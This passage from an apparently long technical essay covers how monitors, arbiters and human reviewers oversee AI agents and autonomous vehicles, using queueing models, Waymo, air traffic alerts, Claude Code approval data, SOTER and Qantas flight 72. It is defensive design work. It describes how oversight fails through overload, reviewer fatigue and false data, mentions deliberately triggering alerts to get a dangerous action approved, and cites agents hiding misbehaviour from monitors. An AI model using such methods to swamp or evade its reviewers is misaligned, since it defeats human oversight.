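| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean wait | Requests still undecided after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40% | 1.3 minutes | 5% |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 37% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes | 78% |

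Increasing the load from 24 to 28.5 requests an hour makes the mean wait almost five times as long. At 30 an hour or more, the queue keeps growing.

Besanson compares the mean wait with the action's "reversibility window", the time during which the company can still undo the action without the cost growing. In SARC's purchasing example, the system waits up to 10 minutes for a decision. A mean wait of 8 minutes is within that limit, while 38 minutes exceeds it.

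The mean is too lenient a test, though. In the same model, the chance that a single reviewer has not decided a request after time t is

e^(−(μ − λ)t)

At 24 requests an hour, more than a third of requests would still be undecided after ten minutes. To decide 95% of them in time, the company would have to limit the load to 12 an hour, which would leave the reviewer idle 60% of the time. Filling that idle time with other work would remove the spare capacity that keeps decisions on time. These figures assume that every request stays in the queue until the reviewer answers it. If expired requests leave the queue, the ones behind them wait less.

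Adding a second reviewer cuts the mean wait at 28.5 requests an hour from 38 minutes to about 35 seconds, because both reviewers are seldom busy at the same time.

If nobody answers within the 600 seconds, SARC denies the purchase. Besanson argues that allowing unanswered requests would disable the approval rule whenever the reviewers were overloaded. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. On Besanson's reading, whether a company provides it depends partly on the length of its queue, which can be measured.

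Denying a request on timeout works for a purchase order, which the agent can usually submit again. But resubmissions add to the load that caused the timeout, so a designer should limit them. Denial is a poor default when waiting does harm, as it would for the database at midnight.

Besanson also suggests adding reviewers, blocking the action outright, or tightening the condition so that the system asks earlier. Asking earlier gives the reviewer more time for each request, but Besanson points out that a tighter condition produces more requests, which lengthens the queue.

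### The San Francisco power cut

The queue model assumes that requests arrive independently, but one cause can produce hundreds at once. This happened to the robotaxi company Waymo when nearly a third of San Francisco lost power on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go (*Autonomously navigating the real world*, 2025). In one day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. So many requests for confirmation arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to worsen the existing congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to park. Waymo doesn't report the number of requests or the waiting times, so the size of the backlog is unclear.

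Even a well-staffed team can fall behind when many requests arrive at once. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request. Together they can handle 2,400 an hour, which might be many times the usual load. But if 200 cars send requests at the same moment, the last one waits five minutes for an answer and may block a junction during that time.

The backlog also affected people outside the cars. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency services. At least three of its cars hindered those services directly, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" and that the cars' software did not appear to have failed.

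Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its main remedy was to reduce the number of checks by giving the cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively. That makes sense if staff nearly always confirmed the car's choice, but Waymo does not report how often they did.

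Another remedy would be to treat related requests as one problem. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff might then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately. An arbiter could group requests that have a common cause, as industrial plants do with alarms, and ask one person whether the traffic signals were out across the whole district. The disadvantage is that one wrong answer would then affect every car.

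Fleets of software agents could produce the same kind of surge, for instance if an expired certificate made them all ask for help. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines failures including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### How people respond to false alarms

The third premise is that reviewers stay reliable. The usual worry is the "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms ignore a true one or respond to it late.

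Psychologists distinguish two kinds of trust in an alerting system. Compliance is acting when the system raises an alert, and reliance is assuming all is well when the system is silent. In theory, false alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance.

In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for the cry-wolf effect in real operations. They analysed aircraft tracks around 495 alerts warning controllers of a possible conflict between two aircraft. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58%.

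Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that controllers did not respond to. But the researchers found no evidence that these were true alerts, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference paper on the work, reports that aircraft did not lose their required separation more often where false alerts were more common.

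This is good evidence that skilled operators can tolerate a system that is wrong almost half the time. It is weaker evidence about people who review an AI agent's actions, because the controllers could find most conflicts on radar without the alert, while an agent's reviewer may know about an action only because a monitor flagged it.

The false-alarm share can also be far higher than the 2009 figure of 45%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months, and experts judged 313 of them false. Similarly, 99.5% of the alerts from a single data-leak classifier in the earlier voting example were false.

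Experiments can separate the effects of false alarms and misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots use a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would pass too close. An automatic alert helped them but was wrong about a quarter of the time. Twelve pilots used a version with equal numbers of false alarms and misses, and twelve others used one that gave four false alarms for every miss.

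| | Equal errors | Mostly false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per 80 aircraft | 10 | 16 |
| Misses per 80 aircraft | 10 | 4 |
| Pilots' ability to identify conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |
| Error in the flying task | 273.7 | 244.7 |

The measure d′ shows how well people tell conflicts from harmless traffic, with zero meaning they are guessing. The pilots who received more false alarms scored much higher, and their error in the flying task was about 11% lower. But they responded about a second later in some conditions, which fits a mild cry-wolf effect.

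These pilots probably flew better because they could safely ignore the traffic display while the alert was silent. Pilots whose system often missed conflicts had to keep checking the display themselves. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain why conflict detection improved so much. Responding later may have helped, because each conflict had more time to become obvious.

The researchers conditionally support setting alerts to favour false alarms over missed hazards. About 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were real, and they expect the cry-wolf effect to grow in systems where fewer than half are. Most monitors of rare hazards fall below half.

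The pilots also tried a three-level alert, which added a "maybe" for borderline cases. It gave no general benefit and sometimes made them slower or less accurate. Software can do less harm after a false alarm if it responds in graduated steps, but graduated alerts do not necessarily help the person who has to interpret them.

Other experiments have found that the two kinds of trust are not fully separate. In several studies, false alarms lowered both compliance and reliance, while misses mostly lowered reliance. This is one reason to think that false alarms are worse than misses, a question Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) ask in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*.

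### Approving an agent's commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless. If 99 in 100 commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them.

Two other findings suggest that many users do approve by habit. When Claude Code presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are willing to object when a question seems worth considering. But they may reject many of these plans out of preference rather than concern for safety. In the study with paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

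About 62% of users have also turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. If a designer adds prompts to make an agent safer, users may therefore end up seeing none of them.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This result agrees with the controlled study but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work.

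### How many actions to escalate

If reviewers get worse as requests accumulate, asking about everything could let more danger through than asking about less. Turan builds a model of this effect. A program gives each of the 125 actions a risk score and escalates those above a threshold. The rest run without review. If ℓ is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, the chance of catching a dangerous one is

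r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can review before fatigue begins. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th request, 90% at the 30th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if every action is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
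| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people. The paper acknowledges this and calls for a human study. The finding that some intermediate rate is best follows largely from the assumption, since a reviewer whose performance declines this steeply will do badly on a long list. The model also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers by resting.

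The figures of 64% and 72% should not guide a real system, because 83 of the 125 actions in Turan's set (66%) needed approval or blocking. Where dangerous actions are rare, the best share to escalate is presumably far smaller.

An example shows how much the curve matters. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, and the requests arrive in random order. Twenty actions look risky, and ten of those are dangerous. Of the other 80, one is dangerous. The table gives the average number of dangerous actions that get through, first with Turan's curve and a capacity of 25, then with rates like those Anthropic measured (17% caught among the first 50 requests and 5% after that).

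| Policy | With Turan's curve | With rates like Anthropic's |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 11 | 11 |
| Escalate the 20 risky actions | 1 | 9.3 |
| Escalate all 100 | 4.9 | 9.8 |

Escalating less is better in both columns, but at the measured rates the improvement is small. Even a fresh reviewer misses 83% of dangerous commands, so escalating fewer commands would not make the reviewer a good safeguard. The company would gain more by blocking the risky actions automatically or by giving the reviewer better evidence.

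Turan's study also shows how a designer could reason sensibly and still choose the wrong policy. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless request, 5 to allowing an action that needed approval, and 50 to allowing one that should have been blocked. If the reviewer is perfect, escalating almost everything gives the lowest penalty, because the program could not score the difficult actions well enough to let any through safely. The calculation leaves out each request's effect on the reviewer's attention. Someone who wants a dangerous action approved can also deliberately trigger extra alerts.

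### What to escalate, and how to ask

Asking a person to decide is most useful when they have information or authority that the software lacks. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends that fixed rules handle exact violations, a model with written criteria handle questions of context, and people make the final decision on the remaining cases. Jarmak cites an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which escalating selected cases to people caught about 15% more misbehaviour by agents than spreading human attention over every case, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The agents in that test were hiding their misbehaviour, so the gain could differ in ordinary work.

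In Anthropic's review of flagged sessions, a model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic used the grades for research, but a company could use the same two scales to order alerts before people read them, with severe actions that nobody requested at the top.

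Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks the agent three times in a row or 20 times in a session. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured for an earlier version, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions, so ordinary false alarms should rarely trigger the switch. The weakness is that control passes to a person just when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. The prompt should therefore tell the user about those blocks, so that they don't mistake it for a routine request.

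A designer can base the number of requests on how many the reviewer can handle. With one reviewer and a ten-minute limit, the queue model allowed about 12 requests an hour. If monitors raise false alarms on 0.4% of harmless actions, 3,000 harmless actions an hour would be enough to reach that limit. At 8.5%, the rate for the first stage of Anthropic's classifier alone, it would take only 141 harmless actions an hour.

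Reviewers may stop paying attention before they run out of time. A reviewer who gets twelve requests an hour sees 96 in an eight-hour shift, and after 50 prompts Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. A company can check its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a harmless test request that looks dangerous, and can reduce their load if they start approving these requests. Jarmak also recommends reviewing a sample of the actions that no monitor flagged, because otherwise nobody would discover what the monitors miss.

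The wording of a request affects the answer too. Jarmak's rules for an agent that wakes its owner at night require it to name the outcome at stake, ask a question the owner can answer in one line, list the options, give a recommendation and explain why the system cannot decide. These rules come from Jarmak's own practice, and their benefit has not been measured.

It is debatable whether the reviewer should see a recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Jarmak describes an experiment with 199 participants in which measures that made people think first, such as answering before they saw the AI's answer, reduced overreliance on the AI. The participants liked the most effective measures least. A reasonable compromise is to show the recommendation immediately if the company can undo the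 action, and otherwise only after the reviewer has given an answer.

Every request also needs a deadline and a stated default. In the database example, the person on duty might receive this message at 11:40 p.m.: "Does the company own this storage account? The agent wants to upload the customer database to it, and the account is not on the approved list. If you do not answer by 11:50, the backup script will copy the data to the spare disk." The person can look up the answer, and the default is harmless if they don't reply.

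An approval that arrives at 11:53 should not restart the upload automatically. By then the script is running, and the agent may have changed the file or the destination. The arbiter should treat the late approval as evidence about the account and rerun all the monitors before it lets the agent upload anything.

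## How the arbiter itself can fail

Even when a person makes the final decision, a program usually has to collect the alerts, enforce the deadline and carry out that decision. The program can act too late, switch too often or rely on bad data. Another controller may also bypass it.

### Alerts that arrive a moment apart

Alerts about simultaneous hazards rarely reach the arbiter at the same instant. In the NASA drone trials that Ancel and colleagues describe, the obstacle monitor ran twice a second and the loss-of-control monitor once a second. Two hazards that arose together could therefore produce alerts almost a second apart, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover almost 10 metres.

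The order in which alerts arrive can change the outcome. Suppose the designer in the database example has ranked handing over to the backup script above stopping the agent. The spending-limit check is a simple comparison, so it recommends stopping within 10 milliseconds, while the anomaly detector takes 400 milliseconds to recommend the backup script. An arbiter that acts on the first alert will stop the agent. If this also shuts down the program that launches the script, the arbiter can no longer hand over to the backup.

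The arbiter could instead wait up to two seconds for every monitor to report. The wait is harmless here because the upload cannot start until the arbiter decides. A drone keeps moving while its arbiter waits, so the arbiter may have to act on the first alert and revise its decision later.

A higher-ranked alert should normally interrupt the current response, but only if the system can safely abandon it. An agent can safely stop copying data to a spare disk, because the original stays intact. But if it stops partway through moving a shop's orders from one database table to another, the orders will be split between the two. The designer should therefore specify where each response can be safely interrupted.

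### Switching back and forth

If a reading hovers around a threshold, the arbiter may pass control back and forth many times. Engineers call this chatter. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it can wear out a vehicle's actuators, interrupt onboard equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers. Three common remedies are:

- **Hysteresis** uses one threshold for switching to the backup and a safer one for switching back, like the deadband on a tank alarm.
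- **A minimum dwell time** keeps the backup in control for a set period after each switch.
- **A latch** keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met.

The table compares hysteresis, a dwell time and a latch on an invented drone that switches to a slower, steadier controller when the wind reaches 10 metres per second. With hysteresis, the normal controller returns only when the wind drops to 8 metres per second or below. The dwell time is three seconds, and the latch holds until the pilot releases it at second 8.

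| Second | Wind (m/s) | Single threshold | Hysteresis | Dwell time | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 1 | 11 | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup |
| 2 | 9 | Normal | Backup | Backup | Backup |
| 3 | 11 | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup |
| 4 | 9 | Normal | Backup | Normal | Backup |
| 5 | 11 | Backup | Backup | Backup | Backup |
| 6 | 7 | Normal | Normal | Backup | Backup |
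| 7 | 7 | Normal | Normal | Backup | Backup |
| 8 | 7 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |

The controller changes six times with the single threshold, four times with the dwell time, and twice with either hysteresis or the latch. Hysteresis would do worse if the wind swung between 7 and 11, but a dwell time limits the rate of switching however much the wind varies. Many designs could reasonably use both. The dwell time should delay only the return to normal control, because delaying the switch to the backup could cause an accident.

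A latch needs a clear release condition. Hobbs and colleagues mention releasing it after a fixed time, when the vehicle reaches a particular state, or when a person decides to after assessing the problem. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system continues its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

### When the backup can hand control back

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, give exact conditions for both switches. SOTER is a programming framework for robots that pairs each untrusted controller with a safe one. A decision module checks the robot's state every Δ seconds and applies two rules:

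1. It switches to the safe controller if any possible commands could take the robot out of the safe region within 2Δ.
2. It switches back only if the robot is in a smaller "safer" region, from which no commands could take it out of the safe region within 2Δ.

The module checks two periods ahead so that the safe controller can run at least once before the robot leaves the safe region. If each period Δ is 0.1 seconds and a drone can fly at 10 metres per second, the module has to allow for 2 metres of movement.

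The second rule makes the handover safe, but guarantees the untrusted controller only one period before control may switch back. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that frequent switching is more likely when the two boundaries are close together, and let the programmer choose the gap. They chose a wide one for the battery. The drone lands if its charge might otherwise fall too low for a safe landing, and the untrusted controller regains control only when the charge is above 85%.

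The drone completed a test course in 10 seconds with the untrusted controller alone, but sometimes collided. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 with SOTER switching between them. In 104 hours of simulated flight, a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times, but the drone crashed 34 times. In each crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer did not run the safe controller soon enough.

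If those crashes are in addition to the 109 successes, the switch came too late in about a quarter of the emergencies. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent this. Software for AI agents often depends on a remote language model whose response time varies much more, so an arbiter that waits for a model's response needs a time limit.

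An agent that regains control should check the current state and make a new plan instead of resuming the old one, just as a late approval should not automatically restart the database upload.

### False data on Qantas flight 72

A protective function can cause an accident if it acts on false data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the pitch-down to one of the three units that supplied the aircraft's air data and inertial measurements.

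The unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, to other systems. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to spikes in the angle-of-attack data by commanding the nose down. The movement injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. An interim ATSB report found that the other two units were working correctly throughout, but the computers failed to filter out some of the spikes.

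*Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, published by flyingpenguin, quotes the investigators' conclusion that the computers' method was generally very effective but could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. In over 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, this was the only known case in which the flaw caused such a command. Airbus then redesigned the method.

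Whether a filter rejects a spike can depend on how soon it follows the previous one. Suppose a simplified filter responds to a sudden jump by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepts the next reading. It removes any isolated short spike, but if another spike arrives just as the hold ends, the filter accepts it as a real measurement.

Taking the middle of the three readings would have excluded the spikes, because two of the units were right. For example, the middle of 2, 2.1 and 50 degrees is 2.1. This method fails if two units report similar wrong values, for instance because ice has frozen both sensors in place.

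### Integrity monitors and interlock monitors

An integrity monitor checks whether the safety system's own information is trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe checks for values outside a reasonable range and for missing "heartbeats", the signals a component sends to show that it is still running. A monitor can also reject stale data. Without such checks, a failed navigation unit could make the F-16's system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground, so the system must not start a recovery if a component it depends on has failed.

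NASA's drone software makes a similar check. The risk assessment sends a missing-data message if its inputs have not arrived on time, as Ancel, Young and colleagues explain in *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*. This message gives the arbiter the "unable to judge" report it needs.

An integrity monitor should disable as little as possible. On Qantas Flight 72, the computers could have ignored one unit and kept the protection running on the other two. When there is only one sensor, disabling the protection may be unavoidable, but the pilot has to know that it is off. An integrity monitor can also raise false alarms, and each one may leave the system unprotected.

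An interlock monitor detects conditions in which it would be unsafe to start a response, even if the alert is correct. An elevator's interlock, for example, prevents the doors from opening while it is moving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two robots joined together, where a sudden manoeuvre by one could damage both. The F-16's system has interlocks for landing, very low speed and excessive angle of attack.

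If an interlock forbids the arbiter's first choice, the arbiter should try its next choice instead of doing nothing. In the database example, an interlock might prevent the backup script from running while another program is writing to the spare disk. If the arbiter first checks for this at 11:50, there may be no time for an alternative. It should check at 11:40 that its planned default can run, and check again just before starting it.

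### A second decision-maker on flight 115

An arbiter can't enforce its ranking on a controller that makes its own decisions. The commercial autopilot on NASA's drone had built-in emergency responses. On flight 115, the team expected the arbiter to command a hover as the drone approached a virtual building. But the autopilot first detected a weak signal on the telemetry link to the ground station and began flying to a landing site.

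The pilot disconnected the research computer within a few seconds and made the drone hover. After about a minute the signal recovered and the flight continued. The incident did no harm, but NASA's ranking did not affect the autopilot's decision. The arbiter monitored a different radio link, the one carrying the pilot's control signals.

NASA's software and the autopilot could have responded differently even to the failure of the same link. In the earlier design described by Ancel and colleagues, NASA's software recommended hovering if the telemetry link failed, whereas the autopilot's response on flight 115 was to go and land. If both had acted, the later command would presumably have replaced the earlier one, regardless of which was safer.

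A designer can reduce this risk by listing every component that can change the system's behaviour, including built-in emergency functions. The arbiter can then monitor those components, or engineers can change their settings to match the arbiter's ranking. If neither is possible, the designer should at least test what happens when the arbiter and one of these components both issue commands. For an AI agent, easily overlooked components might include a cloud provider that suspends accounts automatically and an operating system that stops programs when memory runs out.

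NASA did check whether the autopilot could execute a command before sending it. A separate program, the Autopilot Monitor, applied these rules:

| Command | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Land immediately | None |
| Hover | Healthy navigation and velocity data |
| Land at the assigned place | Healthy navigation and velocity data, and valid landing coordinates |
| Resume the planned route | Healthy navigation and velocity data, valid waypoints, and the pilot's permission |

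These rules sensibly make returning to the route harder than starting any emergency response, and they ensure that one command is always available. But the program checks only whether the autopilot can execute a command, so it would permit an immediate landing on a crowd.

The Autopilot Monitor never rejected a command in flight because the arbiter sent only valid ones. Engineers tested rejection in the laboratory instead. The flights are evidence that the check does not obstruct normal operation, but they did not test whether it would stop a bad command in the air.

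Ancel and colleagues identify coordination between independent decision-makers as a subject for simulation and flight tests in 2024, but give no results. One example is how their system should work with a detect-and-avoid system, which keeps a drone away from other aircraft. If the detect-and-avoid system commanded a turn just as the arbiter commanded a hover, the drone would need a common ranking or a manoeuvre acceptable to both.

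### A single point of failure

All the monitors depend on the arbiter to turn their alerts into a response. In the voting example, three independent classifiers missed 0.0125% of leaks when any one of them could block an upload. If the arbiter failed to act on one alert in 1,000, the share of leaks that got through would rise to about 0.11%, nine times as high, and adding a fourth classifier would hardly lower it.

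The arbiter therefore has to be at least as trustworthy as its most critical function requires. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that under the aviation standard F3269, if the untrusted function would need design assurance level A, the highest level, then the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions that bound it must also meet level A. An arbiter that handles both a spending limit and a dangerous chemical valve has to meet the requirements for the valve. It may be cheaper to give the valve a small separate arbiter, as long as the two arbiters never control the same thing.

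Hobbs and colleagues point out that a modular design puts more of the verification burden on the switch. They also ask who checks the checker, since a monitor for the arbiter would need checking too. A practical answer is to make the last layer very simple. For example, a timer could block the agent's commands if the arbiter stopped sending a heartbeat, although it could not detect an arbiter that kept running but chose badly.

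Comparing an arbiter's decision with a second recommendation helps only if the comparison can affect the result. In NASA's earlier design, the risk assessment recommended a response, and the arbiter calculated its own from the same raw data. If the two differed, the arbiter used its own, so the comparison could never correct the arbiter's mistakes. It would be more useful if a disagreement also alerted the pilot.

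### Testing combinations of alerts

If each of n monitors either raises an alert or stays silent, there are 2ⁿ possible combinations. For ten monitors:

| Monitors raising alerts | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| One | 10 |
| Two | 45 |
| Three or more | 968 |
| Total | 1,024 |

Testing all 45 pairs shows which response wins each two-way conflict. With a simple fixed ranking, that should determine the result for every larger group. But an arbiter whose list has room for only two alerts would pass all 45 tests and could still discard the most serious alert when three arrived.

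Testers can cover pairs of alerts with fewer tests by turning on several alerts at once. For ten monitors, six well-chosen tests include every on-and-off combination of every pair. This is risky for an arbiter, because each test shows only the winning response. If five alerts are on, the test gives little information about how the arbiter would have ranked the other four.

Running all 1,024 combinations of ten monitors is usually feasible in software. At one second per test, they take about 17 minutes. The 33 million combinations of 25 monitors take about nine hours at a millisecond each. Deciding the correct response for each combination is harder, but a program can check general rules, for instance that the arbiter always selects exactly one available response.

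If each of ten monitors can report "alert", "no alert" or "unable to judge", the arbiter can receive 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations of reports. If the drone can be in any of four flight modes when the reports arrive, there are 236,196 cases to test. An arbiter with memory adds many more, because its decision can also depend on the order of the alerts, and ten alerts can arrive in more than 3.6 million orders. Latches and dwell times make the exact timing matter too, and nobody can test every possible timing.

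Ancel and colleagues at NASA used 92 cases to bench-test the model that turns readings into risk estimates. They chose the cases to cover every rule in the model, but did not test combinations across its five subsystems because the subsystems were independent. They found a design error in the first round, corrected it, and repeated all the tests successfully.

That selection makes sense for the risk estimates, which do not affect one another, but less so for an arbiter, which has to choose between their recommendations. NASA tested the arbiter separately, using some of the same cases to generate recommendations. NASA also created conflicts in flight. At one point, two sources recommended landing and one recommended hovering, and the arbiter chose to land.

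### What formal verification adds

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of the system has a property in every possible case. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, use a computer-checked proof system to verify switching between an untrusted controller and a backup. Their general rule divides the safety proof into three parts:

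1. The system starts in a safe state, in which either the untrusted controller may run or the backup can take over.
2. While the untrusted controller runs, the system stays safe, and the backup can still take over when the monitor triggers.
3. The backup keeps the system safe from any state in which it takes over.

If the backup can return control to the untrusted controller, the engineer must also prove that the untrusted controller is allowed to run whenever that happens. The proof assumes limits on what that controller can do, such as a maximum speed, but it does not require knowing how the controller works inside, so the controller can be a neural network.

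One of the examples is a drone that follows another and must keep a minimum distance. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that they had to limit the time between the monitor's checks to

(highest speed − lowest speed) / braking rate

The limit is two seconds for speeds between 10 and 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared. An engineer testing a few typical flights could easily miss such a condition.

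A proof is useful only if engineers implement the conditions they proved. With a check every second and a minimum distance of 30 metres, the follower should begin braking at 50 metres, because it may close in by 10 metres before the next check and another 10 while braking. The switching formula printed in the paper gives 37.5 metres, and this distance gets shorter as checks become less frequent. The formula is probably a misprint, but a programmer who copied it would create an unsafe switch. SOTER's 34 crashes illustrate a similar gap between proof and implementation, because its proof assumes that the safe controller runs on schedule.

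Proofs for several monitors are more limited. Desai and colleagues prove that if every SOTER module satisfies its own safety property, the combined system satisfies all of them, provided no two modules control the same output. Their drone meets this condition because its modules for planning routes, protecting the battery and controlling movement have separate outputs. The theorem does not apply when two monitors request different movements from the same motors.

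In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) describe delivery robots with three monitors that share one decision module. The module prioritizes collision avoidance, then staying inside the permitted area, then battery safety. The programmers chose this order by hand, and the paper describes combining the monitors' decisions as "still a manual step". Slagel and colleagues leave systems with an extra backup or several switching modules to future work.

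An engineer could use formal methods to prove that the arbiter always selects one executable response, never returns control while an alert is active, and never lets a lower-ranked alert interrupt a higher-ranked one. These properties are worth proving, but they do not show that the ranking is right.

### What an arbitration log must record

Investigators need a log to find out whether a bad outcome came from a monitor, the ranking or the execution of the response. The F-16's system has to record data about every automatic recovery. For an arbiter, recording only the chosen response is not enough. A log for the database example could contain these entries:

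| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Every monitor's report and its time, including silence and "unable to judge" | 11:40:00.8: data-leak classifier, alert |
| The source and age of important data | List of approved destinations, nine days old |
| The versions of the monitors and the ranking | Classifier 3.2, ranking 14 |
| The selected response and the rule behind it | Block the upload, because a leak ranks above a delay |
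| Responses the arbiter rejected, with reasons | Stop the agent: the database would be lost at midnight |
| Active latches and timers, and who released them | Upload blocked until a person approves the destination |
| Actions by other decision-makers | 11:41: the cloud provider suspends the storage account |
| What actually happened | 11:58: backup script finished, copy complete |

The last entry matters because a command may fail after the arbiter sends it. The log should also cover periods without alerts. NASA's arbiter recorded a "no operation" status during these periods, so engineers could tell whether a flight had no alerts or the arbiter had stopped working. The agent should not be able to edit the log, and the log should exclude confidential data where possible.

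Engineers can also use logs as tests. NASA's team replayed recorded flights through the software and used an editor to insert failures, such as a lost radio link or a faulty motor. A company could do the same with its agents' logs before changing a ranking. Replay shows what the new ranking would have selected, but not what would have happened next, because the later readings in the log resulted from the original decision.
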